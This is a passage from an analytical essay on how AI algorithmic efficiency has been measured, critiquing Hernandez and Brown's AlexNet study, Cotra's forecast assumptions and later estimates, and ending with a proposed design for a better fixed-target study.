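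Epoch AI's summary of the report says that Cotra relied heavily on OpenAI's study for algorithmic progress but assumed that efficiency would double only every two to three years, up to a limit. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, quotes her reasons. Cotra thought that the published rates came from narrow problems with simple benchmarks, which large groups of researchers could optimise directly. Researchers could not do this for a transformative model that did not yet exist, so progress would have to come indirectly, from techniques developed for other tasks. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. Her other evidence was Grace's survey, which Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who knew it well, read as consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

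The first reason is only partly right about AlexNet, because researchers competed on ImageNet but not to reach AlexNet's level with as little training as possible. Cotra also adjusted in the opposite direction from Hernandez and Brown, who thought their figure was too low for the most advanced systems. She acknowledged the uncertainty, saying that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on the other three main parts of her model and that she expected some readers to prefer a faster rate.

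Alexander compares Cotra's assumptions with estimates based on later data from Epoch AI. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the later estimate was 3.0 times. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected. Physical compute also grew faster than expected, but algorithms account for about three quarters of her underestimate on a logarithmic scale.

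The table shows how much the choice of rate matters. The last column simplifies the forecast by assuming that physical compute grows 2.8-fold a year, as Cotra's figures imply, and that effective compute has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, the distance Alexander mentions.

| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Gain after five years | Years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
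| Cotra's assumption | 1.3 | 3.7 | 22 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.68 | 13 | 18 |
| Later estimate from Epoch AI's data | 3.0 | 243 | 13 |

After five years, Cotra's assumption is too low by a factor of about 65. She slowed the published rate, which accounts for a factor of 3.6. The remaining factor of 18 comes from the gap between the published rate and the later estimate, so the forecast would still have been far off if she had used the 16-month figure unchanged.

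That factor of 18 comes from applying Hernandez and Brown's rate to a different kind of system in later years, and does not mean that they measured AlexNet-level training wrongly. Alexander blames the choice of an easy target. The 3.0 is itself disputed, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts one version of the rate far higher.

Alexander adds that when John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model, the forecast moved to 2030. About half of that shift came from Crox also changing an assumption about how much AI research existing systems could automate, so the move to 2030 overstates the effect of the growth rates.

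Amodei, then chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, drew a similar contrast in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He wrote that a 2020 paper from his team had put algorithmic progress at about 1.68-fold a year, but that progress had probably sped up a lot since, and he guessed that the rate was by then about 4-fold a year. He does not name the paper in the text, but it appears to be Hernandez and Brown's, because their 16-month doubling time works out to 1.68-fold a year and he worked at OpenAI when they published it.

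The two figures probably don't cover the same things. Hernandez and Brown counted only operations and excluded gains from lower-precision arithmetic and from keeping chips busier. Amodei says the older figure leaves out "efficiency and hardware", and he treats better chips as one reason a given level of performance gets cheaper. Later in the essay he uses the 4-fold rate to judge how much less the Chinese company DeepSeek should have paid to train its model. If his 4-fold rate includes hardware improving at the original Moore's law rate of 1.41-fold a year, about 2.8-fold a year is left for algorithms and better use of the chips combined.

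## Where measuring against a fixed target goes wrong

Most later estimates of algorithmic progress are faster than a halving of the required compute every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown measured one level of accuracy, on small networks, with one set of photographs. Later researchers have argued that each of these choices can change the rate.

### The choice of threshold

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, argue that an easy target understates progress. An old network can reach an easy target with a modest amount of extra compute, so a better method saves little. If the target is hard, the old network may be unable to reach it with any amount of compute, in which case the saving is infinite.

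Their alternative has no target. They took 124 published ImageNet models and fitted an equation, in the style of a scaling law, that predicts top-1 accuracy P from compute, number of training images and year:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Compute and images are multiples of what AlexNet used. Because the two terms multiply, a shortage of either compute or data holds accuracy down. The year terms stand for better algorithms, and the halving time follows from how much a year adds to C compared with how much compute adds:

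12 × ln 2 × 0.154 / 0.159 ≈ 8.1 months

Refitting the equation to many random resamples of the data gave a mean doubling time of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. Hernandez and Brown's 16 months is well inside that interval, and Erdil and Besiroglu call the two results consistent.

They then used the equation to calculate a halving time for several targets:

| Top-1 accuracy target | Halving time (months) |
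|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

They conclude from this that the choice of threshold can change the estimated rate about tenfold. But these are predictions from the equation, not measurements, and nearly all of the spread comes from the last row. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time falls by less than a third.

The last row's target of 88% is also higher than the equation allows. Since σ(C) can't exceed 1, accuracy can't exceed σ(D), which is 85.6% in 2012 and 87.8% in 2022 when the fitted numbers are used with ImageNet's own training images. The equation therefore implies that no amount of compute would have been enough in either year. Comparing 2012 with 2022 in this way reproduces the other four rows to within about a tenth of a month. In those rows the target matters only because D rises by 0.019 a year, a number Erdil and Besiroglu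 could not distinguish from zero. If it were zero, every target would give 8.1 months.

AlexNet's top-1 accuracy was about 63%. (One passage in the paper gives 36.7, evidently the error rate.) If the easy target explained the slower published rate, the equation should give about 16 months near AlexNet's level. It gives less than 8, so most of the gap must have another cause. One may be the choice of samples, since Erdil and Besiroglu left out re-implementations and networks found by architecture search, which should exclude EfficientNet, the last network in Hernandez and Brown's trend. They also used the compute of complete training runs, while Hernandez and Brown stopped counting when a network crossed the target.

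Hernandez and Brown also checked their result at ResNet-50's level of accuracy and found that efficiency doubled every 13 to 17 months, about the same as at AlexNet's level. But that comparison used ResNet-50 itself as the baseline, so it doesn't show how much compute AlexNet's design would have needed to reach the same accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu are right that this amount could be enormous.

### Operations and time

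Erdil and Besiroglu also suggest that Hernandez and Brown missed progress in software. Modern libraries have faster routines, developed over years, so re-running AlexNet with them would narrow its disadvantage against newer networks.

Hernandez and Brown counted multiplications, not training time, so a faster library that carries out the same multiplications in fewer seconds would not change their results. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated compute mainly from each network's architecture, dataset and number of epochs, so faster libraries should not have affected their figures much either.

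Gains measured in the two units differ greatly. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, entrants train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set loss as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, cites two analyses of progress since the original GPT-2 training in 2019. In both, the number of operations needed fell about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, and in one, the total speedup on fixed hardware was 707-fold. Over seven years, those annual rates reduce operations 27- to 41-fold. The remaining factor of about 20 comes from performing the operations faster, with lower-precision arithmetic and better use of memory.

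For a small, fixed target in language, efficiency improves at almost the same annual rate as AlexNet's 1.68-fold when measured in operations, but about 2.5-fold a year when measured in training time. Researchers still mix the two measures. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency by the compute needed for a given capability, then illustrates it with a 700-fold fall in training time.

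### Scale and the reference algorithm

Better evidence that the target matters comes from language models. Gundlach and colleagues, whose ablations left most of the estimated progress unexplained, went on to test whether the saving from a new method depends on the size of the training run. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one piece at a time. Their models had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and trained on the same collection of web text. For each kind they fitted:

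loss − 1.9 = A × compute^(−α)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the floor, the loss that no model can get below because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for a modern Transformer, so the two curves move apart as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, 2.5 above it. The measured efficiency gain is therefore almost four times as large at the harder target, although the methods being compared are the same.

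The switch to Transformers is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, unlike most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested. A Transformer without several refinements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so the refinements saved about the same fraction of compute at every size.

Their extrapolated curves, combined with some estimates from other papers, give a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012 at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the trend level of compute for notable models in 2023. The switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352 in that total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in ten years.

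AlexNet-level training is at the small end of this range, taking about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2012 and about 10¹⁶ with EfficientNet-b0. If image networks behave like language models, the 44-fold gain could be right for small training runs and far too low for large ones. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of effective compute would then also be too low, because they multiplied a small-scale efficiency gain by the growth in large training runs. Measuring at a small scale can also miss an invention completely. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy in which a miniature vision Transformer did badly when limited to the compute of a 1989 network, even though much larger vision Transformers are among the strongest models in Erdil and Besiroglu's dataset.

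The extrapolation is fragile, however. Gundlach and colleagues' largest models were tiny by 2023 standards. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% lowers the estimate from 3,360 to 485 or raises it to 35,860, depending on the direction of the change. They did not test image networks.

They also found that the rate of progress can depend on the reference algorithm. They considered a series of Transformers trained with more compute each year. Each uses a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each input. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs, but it makes no annual progress against ordinary Transformers because it is always twice as efficient as they are. Nobody invents anything new during the series, and the 63% appears because LSTMs fall further behind as the training runs grow.

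In the AlexNet measurement, the choice of old network doesn't affect the annual rate of improvement. The target is fixed, so the old method's compute is a single number, and choosing a different old network multiplies every gain in the series by the same factor. The choice changes the rate only when the target rises each year, as it does when researchers estimate effective compute at the frontier. But the rate from a fixed target applies to only one scale.

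How well the old method is tuned matters at any scale. Gundlach and colleagues first trained their LSTM with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, using the settings a 2017 paper recommended. Removing dropout lowered the best loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On their fitted LSTM curve, the same improvement would take roughly eight times as much compute, which is about the Transformer's entire advantage at the easy target.

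The speedrun has a similar problem. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 records cut the training time 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques entrants took directly from papers or libraries, 3.0 to adaptations of existing work, and only 1.6 to ideas invented for the contest. Much of the apparent progress came from bringing the starting code up to date with existing research.

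### Gains from better data

Hernandez and Brown used only ImageNet, which kept their comparison clean but hid a way of saving compute that may matter more than the design of the network.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effects of better data and better models separately for language models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained combinations of recipes and collections with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Since loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. Better data reduced the compute needed 12.0-fold, and better models 3.7-fold.

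The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold in six years, a halving every 13 months. (The match with the AlexNet figure is a coincidence.) A study that held the data fixed, as Hernandez and Brown's did, would have found only the 3.7-fold gain, a halving every 38 months.

I would not carry the factor of 12 over to large models, and Patel and Han don't either. 

They point out that a small model gains a lot from careful filtering because it has little capacity, while a large one can handle worse text and may suffer if filtering leaves too little text. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. For images, the only evidence is indirect and concerns the quantity of data, not its quality. In Erdil and Besiroglu's fit, larger datasets explain 12 to 15% of the accuracy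 gained between AlexNet and three of the largest later models.

### Regressions on published models

Researchers can avoid choosing a target by fitting one equation to many published models, as Erdil and Besiroglu did. Ho and colleagues did this for language models in 2024. According to Gundlach and colleagues' summary, they found a halving time of 8 months, and theirs is the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that the ablations could not explain. (The two figures fit only loosely, since 22,000-fold takes under ten years at that pace.)

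Such a regression has to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, and newer models had both. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that compute grew about 4.1-fold a year. If some methods save more at larger scale, gains that came from bigger training runs can appear in the regression as gains from the passing of time. Parker Whitfill objected in 2025 that published models are a biased sample, because the compute a model used is correlated with how efficient its method was. Correcting for this might cut the estimated gain about tenfold, to 2,200-fold over the same period, which would still mean that the compute needed halved about every twelve months.

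Other estimates support Ho and colleagues less than they seem to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares their 8 months with figures equivalent to 6 and 7.5 months, but neither figure comes from measuring training compute at a fixed level of performance. The 6 comes from Amodei's guess of 4-fold a year, and the 7.5 from the falling prices of open models after an allowance for cheaper hardware.

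### Measures in use in late 2026

Much of the recent discussion uses measures of capability instead of efficiency. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. The index covers far more than AlexNet's one test, but it again makes it hard to tell whether gains come from better methods or more compute.

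In November 2026 OpenAI released a different kind of series, which tracks models' loss after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare models by this loss. OpenAI measured it for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of data from its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

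This series plots loss on a fixed test against release date, without holding compute fixed, so a steeper line could mean better algorithms, larger training runs or both. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The published losses don't rule this out. Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, which may affect the scores.

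Pretraining loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and made the same point about reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress loss misses for models whose parameters are public. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores, with a 95% interval from 35 to 75%. A fixed-target study that used only pretraining loss could therefore miss about half of the progress.

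Measuring efficiency at the frontier without an outdated reference requires data that few outside AI companies have. Davidson (2026) guesses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the companies already do this by comparing each new model with the previous year's methods. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The company's scaling curve shows that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the efficiency gain is about 3.3-fold.

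Some of that gain may exist only because the 2026 run was larger. To exclude that part, Davidson would train a model using the 2026 methods and the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, the gain at constant scale would be 2.5-fold. He expects this correction to be small, because compute grows much less in a year than in a decade. The argument is sensible, but the data needed to test it are private. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the companies among the biggest unknowns in the field.

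### A better fixed-target study

Researchers outside the companies can still improve on the 2020 design at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues' final experiments took three days on eight older graphics cards. A similar study could proceed as follows:

1. Choose several targets, from one that the oldest method reaches easily to one near its limit. If a method never reaches a target, report that instead of a ratio.
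2. Give every method the same tuning budget, including the oldest, and record compute often enough that one epoch more or less doesn't change the result.
3. Train each method at several sizes, fit a curve of performance against compute, and report the saving at each scale. Mark clearly where the curve goes beyond the experiments.
4. Repeat some of the runs with older and newer data, and score them on a test that doesn't favour either dataset.
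5. Report operations, training time and cost separately.
6. Every year, add the best current method as a new reference and run it at both the old and the new budget. Keep the old references too, so that the series remains comparable.
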